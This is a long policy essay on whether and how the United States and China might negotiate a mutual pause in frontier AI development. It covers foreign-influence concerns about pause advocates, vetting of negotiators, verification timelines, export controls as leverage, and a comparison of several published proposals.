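The State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983) named NATO's missile decision as the principal Soviet target in Western Europe. The New York Times' *K.G.B. Officers Try to Infiltrate Antiwar Groups* (1983) reported that Denmark and Switzerland had exposed KGB officers, posing as diplomats, who tried to influence anti-missile groups or buy their way into them. Western counterintelligence officers considered these cases their best evidence, but acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of opponents of nuclear weapons were not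 dupes of the KGB.

Most of these accounts came from Western officials during the argument over the missiles. The officials may have missed well-hidden operations, but they had little reason to play down what they found. The Soviet Union had money, a loyal party in the United States and a large protest movement that already shared many of its goals. It still failed in its main aim of stopping the missiles, which NATO began deploying in November 1983.

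### What support for a pause reveals about a person

As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 people work on AI policy in the United States and 50 of them are Chinese agents. Suppose 60 percent of the agents favor a pause, but only 10 percent of everyone else does. Then 30 agents and 995 other people favor a pause, so about 3 percent of its advocates (30 out of 1,025) are agents.

In this example, an advocate of a pause is almost six times as likely to be an agent as the average person in AI policy, but the chance is still only 3 percent. The next table changes the assumptions about the agents and keeps everyone else's opinions the same.

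| Agents among the 10,000 | Agents who favor a pause | Pause advocates who are agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 60% | 3% |
| 50 | 100% | 5% |
| 500 | 60% | 24% |
| 1,430 | 60% | 50% |

About one person in seven across the whole field would have to be a Chinese agent for the commenter's suspicion to be true of half the pause advocates. If China's agents were no more likely than anyone else to support a pause, as in the first row, a person's support for a pause would not make them any more or less likely to be an agent.

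The first row may be closer to the truth than it seems. Soviet leaders publicly backed the freeze while their agents tried to influence the movement, whereas Beijing publicly attacked the best-known American appeal to slow AI development. A government would not normally promote an idea by attacking it, though the attack could be a trick.

A 3 percent chance that a pause advocate is an agent is too small to discredit the advocate's argument, but it is large enough to matter when choosing a delegation. If Washington picked twenty negotiators at random from the pause advocates in the example, the chance of including at least one agent would be about 45 percent. Picking them from the whole field would reduce this to just under 10 percent, which is still too high because the negotiators will know the American bottom line.

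Suppose that security vetting catches four agents in five and wrongly rejects one honest person in twenty. The chance that a group of twenty pause advocates includes an agent would fall from 45 percent to about 12 percent. Vetting all 1,025 advocates would exclude 24 agents and about 50 innocent people, so it works but treats some people unfairly. The 945 honest advocates who passed would still want a pause for the same reasons, and critics would still have to answer those reasons.

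### What China has done in the American AI debate

China-linked operators have tried to influence American opinion on AI, but the documented cases concern data centers and tariffs, not pause talks. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned. One group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to produce comments and comic strips blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. The other group produced cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts got little or no visible response.

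Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of influence campaigns, as saying "The debate existed already." In August the social media company X reported a similar finding. Of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, it had identified about 200 that were posting manipulatively about American AI and energy policy. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported this alongside a survey in which 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area. OpenAI and X's owner, Elon Musk, both need data centers, so neither had an obvious reason to play down Chinese influence on the debate.

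Other accusations depend on weaker evidence. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) blamed opposition to data centers on Chinese and Russian state media, a network of left-wing American nonprofits, and European billionaires. The institute mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that the report had little direct evidence of a coordinated campaign, and several of the groups it named denied any Chinese funding or involvement. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks foreign influence online, told NPR, "We haven't found much." He could not rule out secret payments but thought China had no need to make them. Masley, in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed a separate report of $39 million in foreign donations to groups opposing data centers and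 found that it mostly concerned private European philanthropy.

Even the Bitcoin Policy Institute accepted that the United States and China might someday have to negotiate on AI safety. It objected to foreign influence on the debate before any such negotiations.

The accusations against AI safety groups conflate foreign control with foreign benefit. In *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, Siegel (2026) describes prominent Americans who call the movements to slow AI and stop data centers psychological operations that China backs "or at least" benefits from. Musk used the term for a former Anthropic employee's resignation post. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, found it revealing that China had no comparable "doomer" groups pressing for a pause. But a closed political system would have few independent protest groups whether or not its government was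 paying for protests abroad.

Sacks had earlier blamed American money, accusing Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, of buying a global publicity campaign (Fortune, 2025). Open Philanthropy said it supported nonpartisan work on both the risks and the benefits of AI. In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made a similar case in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, tracing links among donors, nonprofits and politicians. Wealthy donors who coordinate their spending on AI safety are not agents of China, though readers may reasonably want to know who pays for advocacy.

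Spies could also find more useful targets than pause advocates. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe an allegation that a former executive of the computing company Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive. The suspicions concerned chip supply rather than talks about a pause, and Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

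### Chinese experts with government posts

The state links of Chinese experts who speak to Americans about AI are often public. On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders discussed AI's dangers with two American safety advocates and two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Xue, a professor at Tsinghua University, advises China's cabinet, the State Council, and chairs a national committee on governing AI. Zeng heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Bitcoin Policy Institute cited these positions and both men's many appearances in Chinese state media as evidence of foreign influence.

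According to Domino Theory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Five months later, Bessent discussed AI with a Chinese vice-premier.

An audience should not treat Xue as an independent academic when he discusses Chinese policy. But his government post makes him more useful in an unofficial dialogue, because he is more likely to know what Beijing would accept. A Chinese professor with no official ties might speak more freely but have less to report. Organizers can make any official ties clear by stating each speaker's posts at the start.

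### Precautions for negotiators

A government can protect its negotiating position without blocking talks by letting only its official delegation make or accept proposals. Outside experts could then advise but not concede anything, and the government would have to worry about the rival's influence on a few delegates rather than on a whole movement. But officials may know less about AI than the researchers they leave out, and they have less freedom to explore ideas their government has not approved, though Nitze and Kvitsinsky did so on their walk in the woods.

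Vetting should look at money, contacts and undisclosed obligations, not at whether someone favors a pause. It should also cover investments in AI companies, since an adviser who would lose a lot of money from a pause has a conflict of interest too. Vetting takes time, and it will tend to exclude people who have worked in China or with Chinese researchers, even though those people may understand the other side best.

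One reader in the Astral Codex Ten thread predicted that the fight over talks would move to "which negotiators do we pick?" It probably would, but vetting would then be feasible, because investigators can check twenty names but not everyone who has ever signed an open letter.

Negotiators also need limits on what they may reveal. They could discuss how to count the computing power in a training run, for example, without explaining how an American company trained its latest model. These limits make spying less rewarding, but they also make verification harder, and a delegation that cannot disclose anything important will have trouble working out an inspection system. Secrecy hindered verification in the test-ban talks by hiding the American error about Soviet earthquakes.

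Outside the delegation, the main protection is disclosure. American law requires many people who do political work for foreign governments to register as foreign agents. In a July letter from the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026), six House members asked the Justice Department to check whether groups lobbying on AI infrastructure or export controls should register, and whether they were properly disclosing money tied to hostile governments. Such a check would be fair if investigators traced funding and applied the same rule to every side. Choosing targets by their opinions would mostly frighten American critics of the AI industry.

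Refusing to talk would protect less than its supporters expect. Any Chinese agents in American AI policy could still work for looser chip controls or a pause by the United States alone. A refusal would keep them out of a delegation, but good vetting would do the same without giving up whatever the talks might achieve.

Chinese officials also seem to suspect American motives, judging by their responses to the Geneva talks and to Amodei's essay. A Chinese official who recommended a pause while America was ahead could face the same accusation as an American pause advocate, and would probably have more to fear from it. Beijing will therefore also have reason to send cautious people and let them reveal little. If both governments take every precaution, their delegations may be secure but have almost nothing to tell each other, so the governments would need to agree early on some technical facts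 that both can disclose.

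## Proposals for offering a pause without giving one away

Several people outside government have designed offers that would let the United States raise a pause with China without first slowing its own AI labs. Neither government had publicly made any of these offers by early December 2026, so the case for each offer depends on guesses about how Beijing and Washington would respond.

### Red lines and green lines

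Supporter, a speaker in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, suggests that the two countries build the means of pausing before they need it. They would monitor each other's data centers and agree on a red line that would start a pause. They would also agree on green lines, which are ways of controlling advanced AI that both want to see before development continues. Neither country would have to slow down when it signed, but both would have to accept monitoring, which Supporter thinks could be less intrusive than nuclear monitoring has been.

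The scheme doesn't specify what happens to the country that is behind. Suppose China trails by seven months. If both countries must stop as soon as either one reaches the red line, China stays seven months behind for the whole pause. If each must stop only when its own models reach the line, America stops first and China catches up about seven months later. China would resist the first rule and America the second. A red line based on an incident, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital, would stop both at once and preserve the American lead. Anyone proposing a red line has to decide how much of that lead to preserve, and the two governments may find this harder to agree on than the line itself.

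Ending a pause raises other problems. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reprints questions by Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy who worked in the Trump White House. Ball asks what measure would show that a pause had achieved its goal, who would decide, and what would happen if only one country was satisfied.

Supporter answers the first question only in outline. Researchers have no agreed test of whether people can control a model more capable than themselves, so the green lines would at first be a promise to develop one. Supporter wants both governments and the scientific community to have input on the decision, but doesn't say who would make it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is more specific. It would put the agreement under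 an Executive Council with the United States and China as its first members. Other powerful states could join later, but the drafters want to keep the number small so that the council can act quickly.

When the two members of a council disagree, neither has a majority, so the default outcome matters a great deal. If the pause continues until both agree to end it, a country that gains from the pause can keep refusing to end it. China might do so while it built up its chip industry. If the pause expires unless both agree to renew it, as Eisenhower's one-year test halt did, the country that wants to race only has to wait. People who think AI could kill everyone will want the first rule, but a government that fears losing a lead forever is more likely to sign an agreement with the second.

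*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how such agreements might end, describes two forms of enforcement in existing proposals. The first, like most treaties, relies on sanctions for violations or a referral to the UN Security Council, which could not act against the United States or China because both have a veto. Under the second, the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Keys would be much harder to ignore than a resolution. They would also resolve Ball's disagreement in favor of whichever government wanted to stay paused, and it is hard to imagine the Pentagon or the Chinese army accepting that early in a negotiation.

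Ball's remaining questions are about third countries. If American investors could fund laboratories elsewhere and American researchers could move to them, some AI development would continue abroad despite a two-country pause. He asks whether governments would have to impose capital controls or revoke researchers' passports, which he notes are common measures in autocracies. He also asks whether the agreement would have to include every country that could host large data centers.

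Chips are easier to restrict than people, which partly answers Ball's worry. A researcher who moves abroad still needs many thousands of advanced chips for a large training run, and the American rule of November 2026 already requires licenses to ship them to several of the countries where researchers would most likely go. Restricting chips may be enough for a pause of a year or two. In a longer pause, the worry would become more serious, because better algorithms would let a laboratory do more with fewer chips.

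A long pause has another weakness. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing even if everyone complies, so a country that cheats later can reach the frozen frontier faster. Suppose, as an invented example, that China would need 12 months to close the gap secretly with the chips it has when the pause begins, and that its stock of chips doubles every year. Ignoring chips that arrive during the effort, the same work would take six months if China began a year into the pause, and three months if it began after two years. Inspectors who visited every four months would have several chances to catch the 12-month effort but could miss the three-month one.

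The paper applies its test to a scenario called Plan A, in which the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. After five annual doublings, the 12-month effort in the example would take about 11 days. Negotiators would need to limit the growth of both countries' chip stocks or make inspection nearly continuous. A red-line agreement with a fixed inspection schedule will get weaker each year.

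### Krueger's sequence from companies to states

David Krueger, the speaker at the pause protests whom Alexander quotes, is more concerned with who moves first. In his sequence, company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and then the pause becomes international. He stresses that the United States does not pause unilaterally at any step.

AI companies can offer a conditional pause without giving one away only if they choose the condition carefully. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other leading American AI companies each promise to stop once the rest promise the same. As soon as the last one signs, American development stops while Chinese companies carry on. To avoid this, the American companies have to make their promises depend on Chinese companies too, or on an agreement between the American and Chinese governments.

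Such a promise would not slow anything by itself, but it could help a president who wanted to negotiate. If the companies agreed in writing to legal limits, China would find it easier to believe that Washington could hold them back. Amodei's plan of September 2026 was riskier because companies in democracies would have limited their pace before any agreement with China. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader that advances more slowly than the follower can through its own research gets overtaken unless it finishes first. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead shortens the time the follower would later need to catch up.

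The main objection to Krueger's sequence is that it would stall at the second step. He concentrates on American companies because he thinks China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating. China does regulate AI heavily, but this is poor evidence that it is interested in stopping training. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, explains that the rules mostly address deepfakes, politically unwelcome answers and threats to social stability. Chinese companies have less computing power and believe that rapidly self-improving AI is still far off. If anything, Chan writes, they are trying to move faster.

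Krueger could reply that the company step is useful anyway, because American companies give up nothing until China agrees. This is right as long as the companies keep that condition. But after a year of waiting, critics and employees might ask a company that has called a pause necessary why it is still building, and the company might drop the condition.

### Salib's threat of throttling

In October 2026, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein started from the premise that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They concluded that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Washington could throttle China by tightening restrictions on chips and chip-making tools, or by restricting trade more widely. If China agreed to a deal, the United States would also have to slow its own laboratories.

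The premise fits what Chinese and European commentators say. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* gives reasons for China to expect its position to improve. Chinese models seem to be closing the gap with American ones, and China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. In the US, local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data center projects in the first quarter of 2026. A slowdown now would hold China back just as these advantages began to matter.

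A threat can change this calculation by making refusal worse. Suppose China is seven months behind and expects to catch up in three years. A deal that freezes the gap at seven months is worse for China than no deal. If China believes it would fall 18 months behind without a deal, the same deal looks attractive. But if Salib and Goldstein mean their premise literally, no threat is enough by itself, because China would still be accepting second place permanently. The offer would also need to give China a way to catch up eventually, such as an expiry date or a common ceiling that Chinese companies could reach.

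A government could also offer to share the benefits of AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a fictional scenario in which an American company automates almost all remote work and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments then make a deal in which China mainly checks that America is moving slowly, and China might receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. In this scenario the country that is behind makes the threat, but an offer to share the gains would give either government less reason to carry out a threat.

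The strongest objection to throttling is that China can retaliate. Chan told NDTV in September that Washington had to be careful because Beijing could restrict rare earths, and that American data centers depend on many Chinese components. A threat to slow Chinese AI could therefore slow American AI too. An analyst quoted by Domino Theory in late 2025 called chips and rare earths a form of "mutual deterrence". According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, Trump backed down in the 2025 trade war after China retaliated effectively. Beijing would remember this when judging a new threat.

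A narrower threat would be easier to believe. The November rule on overseas data centers came three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi met Trump anyway. GZERO Media thinks the administration calibrated the rule to avoid antagonizing China too much. That suggests a limit on how far Washington can go, but the meeting also shows that the United States can tighten chip controls without ending talks. A broad threat to Chinese trade would invite the retaliation that worked in 2025, and American businesses would soon ask the president to withdraw the threat.

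Throttling that gets both sides to slow down might suit even people who want a slower race and care little about who leads. They should be careful, though, because a failed threat leaves the countries with fewer ties and the same incentive to race.

### McGuire's case for narrow talks and tighter controls

Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, that China would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. McGuire worked on arms control with Russia before joining the National Security Council. He notes that the United States sent technical experts to Geneva in 2024, while China sent diplomats. He also says that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline.

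McGuire sees three ways to change China's attitude. The United States could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope it behaved well. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the controls while holding talks only about safety, not about the controls. He prefers the last option. He estimates it could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, because China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American companies will.

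He thinks that once China was far behind and frightened of American AI, it would welcome even modest limits on American systems. He also thinks it would keep its promises, because superior American models would help Washington detect and punish cheating. He accepts that China would have little leverage in such a negotiation.

This plan would be slow, because a lead measured in months can't grow by more than one month per month, even if the follower stands still. Going from eight months to 18 would take at least ten months, and reaching 24 would take at least 16. If the controls only halved the speed at which China reproduced American laboratories' past progress, those times would double to 20 and 32 months. McGuire writes that AI models are doubling in capability every four months, which would mean five doublings in 20 months. Someone who expects the greatest danger within a year or two cannot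 wait for this leverage to build up.

A bigger lead could also make the United States less willing to stop. A president with a two-year lead and models that frightened Beijing would face strong pressure to use the advantage. McGuire explains why China would then want a deal but says less about why the United States still would. His best answer is that terrorists with AI-designed biological weapons would threaten both countries, which requires them to cooperate over the long term. That is a good reason to share safeguards but a weaker reason to accept a mutual pause.

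Chinese state media object that pressure confirms Beijing's suspicion. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* warned in October that Washington could present one-sided limits as arms control. It predicted a cycle in which restrictions push China to develop its own technology and Washington treats this as a new threat. Global Times' *US AI ‘speed debate’ should overcome Cold War mentality* argued that a slowdown designed to freeze an American advantage would struggle to win trust or equal participation.

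McGuire can reply that the suspicion came first. Chinese officials complained of containment in Geneva, and neither Trump's openness to selling H200 chips nor the delays of 2026 persuaded Beijing to accept limits. He thinks concessions on chips would only help China catch up. Controls also have not stopped China from attending talks. But attending talks is a much smaller step than opening a data center to inspectors, and nothing in 2026 tested whether pressure would get China to allow inspections.

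The evidence on the technical effects of controls is better, but mixed. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has made 7-nanometer chips without the most advanced lithography machines. Smaller numbers generally mean more advanced chips, and SMIC has reportedly made 5-nanometer ones too, though at high cost and with many defects. The magazine concludes that hopes of freezing a capability gap have repeatedly been too optimistic. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China. The controls may also have made open models, which companies can run and adapt themselves, more valuable there.

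On the other side, *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a December column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that renewed controls on chips and distillation were noticeably slowing Chinese progress within weeks. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* notes that an index of Chinese technology shares fell 13 percent in two weeks. The drop shows that investors expect trouble, but not that Chinese models will fall another ten months behind.

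### Export controls as something to trade

Many people who favor both a pause and export controls argue that the controls provide the leverage needed for a pause. If China could buy all the chips it wanted, they argue, the United States would have much less to offer or threaten. Hal Brands makes a related point in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), writing that a country considering slowing down must get serious about securing Chinese restraint in return.

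But export controls give Washington leverage only if China can get relief from them by making concessions. McGuire wants to keep the controls out of the talks, so Chinese negotiators could not earn any relief there. The pressure might still make them more cooperative in time, but they would not know which concession Washington wanted or what they would receive for it. Salib and Goldstein's threat is closer to a bargain because it is meant to get a mutual deal.

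The American government would also have to be able to deliver any relief from export controls that it offers. GZERO Media expects Congress to add further controls to the annual defense bill. If Congress allows no exceptions, the controls would give stronger protection, but a president could not offer to lift them in exchange for inspections.

Both governments already trade relief from these restrictions for other things. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how the United States eased controls on H200s and on some mid-range chips and equipment, while China suspended export controls on rare earths until November 2026. Beijing has since avoided the H200s to protect its own chipmakers, according to NDTV. Because American negotiators have already traded some relief for rare earths, they have less to offer for a pause, and China may not want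 all of what is left.

Chips are also an awkward concession because once a Chinese company has received them, Washington can't take them back if China breaks its promise. Rented computing power is different because the owner can cut it off. The Hindustan Times column defends the earlier policy of letting Chinese developers use offshore data centers, partly because it drew business away from Chinese chip factories and gave the United States a possible way to see the data going in and out.

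Under the November rule, many of the data centers that serve Chinese companies need American licenses. The United States could offer some of these licenses in return for monitoring, and let Chinese companies use the machines to run finished models but not for large training runs. China would gain something useful during a pause, and Washington could withdraw it within days. China would object to depending on computers that its rival could switch off, and would probably keep building its own. American hawks would object that Chinese engineers might disguise training as ordinary use. But monitoring a few rented data centers would be easier than monitoring every data center in China, and both governments would learn whether their methods worked.

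### Talks without a deal

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, thinks it is a mistake to seek a package deal. In The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, she argues that talks should show each country enough of what the other fears and how the other is responding. Otherwise, she says, each will assume the worst and use its suspicion as an excuse to speed up. She wants to keep the talks separate from economic competition, and says governments should not trade chip access for promises about shared dangers.

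This proposal would require little of either country. Officials and outside experts would talk more often, including in unofficial meetings. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen of these since 2023. Companies would also publish more about safety. Thorbecke cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. But Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026.

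Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, also think the two countries have plenty to discuss although they are not ready to slow down. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, published in the newsletter Sinocism, describes how such talks could be organized. Officials would meet every quarter in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, with working groups in between, and would not try to resolve the wider competition. Bishop, who says he created the proposal with an AI called Astra, wants Bessent and He Lifeng to lead the dialogue so that it has political weight. Both men also negotiate tariffs, so his plan would give up some of the separation that Thorbecke wants.

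David Sacks, Trump's adviser, argues against relying on Chinese assurances. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). That is a serious problem for a pause but much less of one for exchanging test results or warnings, because the United States would not stop anything based on what it heard. In the same report, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University accepts that a formal agreement may be nearly impossible but says the presidents need only create political space by acknowledging the risks to both countries.

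The harder problem is that information can have the opposite of the effect Thorbecke wants. If Chinese officials showed that their laboratories were very close behind American ones, some Americans would demand more speed. Information calms a race when each side has been exaggerating the other's recklessness or progress, but it may only confirm fears that are accurate. Thorbecke could fairly answer that governments already act on guesses about each other, and that accurate fears are a better basis for policy than inaccurate ones.

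### The argument from self-interest

The Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute in Washington, wants to go further and put slower development on the agenda. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that talks require self-interest rather than trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an uncontrolled AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The institute thinks Beijing probably worries most about an American laboratory rushing out a dangerous model, so Beijing should want to know how Washington plans to prevent this.

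It suggests that American officials begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in, let the Chinese ask questions, and then ask outright whether China is open to mechanisms for pacing. It also lists five results to aim for:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings
- a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
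- a commitment by both countries to publish research on aligning and controlling AI
- a joint statement by the two presidents about loss of control

The September summit produced an agreement on the first and a regular dialogue that resembles the third, though the dialogue has no announced mandate to discuss pacing. The definition would be the most useful for a later pause because it could become a red line. China's state broadcaster had asked in a post for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition, so Chinese negotiators might agree to discuss a definition.

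The same post demanded proof that American rules bind American companies. The institute says Washington has largely met this demand already. The Trump administration used a secret licensing system to restrict the release of several American models, and it kept two of Anthropic's off the market for weeks, while exempting Chinese open models. But secret rules can't reassure a foreign government, so the institute wants the administration to publish them.

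One of the five proposals, publishing research on alignment and control, would keep some of its value if China did not reciprocate. If only American laboratories published, Chinese companies could still use the research to make their models safer, and Americans would benefit because those models circulate around the world. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a company could lose part of its advantage by publishing it. The institute limits its proposal to alignment and control for this reason, but many papers would be hard to classify.

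Fear of an American accident is also an incomplete reason for China to pause. It gives Beijing a reason to want American laboratories to slow down, but Chinese laboratories could still speed up. Chan's account of Chinese thinking makes this likely, since officials who believe the danger at home is distant have little reason to restrain companies that are trying to catch up. The institute's argument works better for getting China to the first meeting than for getting it to accept limits. Bessent's remark that "We can't pause" because the Chinese won't shows that Washington has a similar problem.

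Work on the incentives gives some grounds for hope. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. *Agreements Have a Clock* also finds that both can gain from restraint, through a lower risk of catastrophe and lower costs, but that mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. If both countries would prefer to stop together, talking can help by changing what each expects the other to do. If either would rather keep going while the other stops, its rival has little reason to trust its assurances without inspection. The talks of 2026 did not establish which of these preferences China or the United States holds.

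### How the designs compare

| Design | Does America slow before agreement? | What China loses by stalling | Deadline | What remains if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green lines | No | Little, until a crisis makes the terms urgent | None, only a trigger | Draft definitions, perhaps some monitoring |
| Companies first, then states | No, if the companies' condition includes China | Little | None | Public promises by companies |
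| Threat of throttling | No | Chips or trade, once Washington acts | The threat needs one | Restrictions and probably retaliation |
| Narrow talks, tighter controls | No | Computing power, month by month | None | A larger American lead and a more self-reliant China |
| Mutual visibility | No | Information about American systems | None | Contacts and what each side has learned |
| Talks on pacing | No | A say in how America handles dangerous models | Only a date for the next meeting | A warning channel and published research |

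None of these designs requires the United States to slow down first, so the most common objection to pause talks does not apply to them as written. Poor execution could still bring the result critics fear, for example if American companies adopted a condition that excludes China, or if Washington held back a new chip rule to protect a meeting.

Stalling is the greater problem. Under the red-line scheme, China could discuss definitions for years while its chip industry grew. McGuire's controls would stay in place whether China stalled or cooperated, so they would penalize both equally. Only the throttling proposal makes the penalty depend on China's answer, as NATO's 1979 decision did, but it is also the most likely to start a trade war.

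McGuire and Thorbecke both want to keep chip controls out of safety talks. McGuire fears that China would use the talks to weaken the controls, while Thorbecke fears that bargaining over chips would spoil cooperation on safety. Salib and Goldstein's proposal, however, requires linking the two. The two governments could hold separate talks. Technical staff could discuss incidents and testing regardless of any dispute over chips, while political negotiators discussed a pause and any relief from controls together. The governments could then still warn each other if the pause negotiations failed.

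Washington could use the licenses for overseas data centers to set a deadline without threatening all of China's trade. It could issue some of them for a year and renew them only if the two countries had by then agreed on how to measure a training run and tested a way to monitor one. If China did nothing, it would lose access without the United States having to announce a new punishment. The demand is also small enough for Beijing to meet without accepting second place. The plan would depend on the Commerce Department letting the licenses lapse after a year if the conditions were not met.
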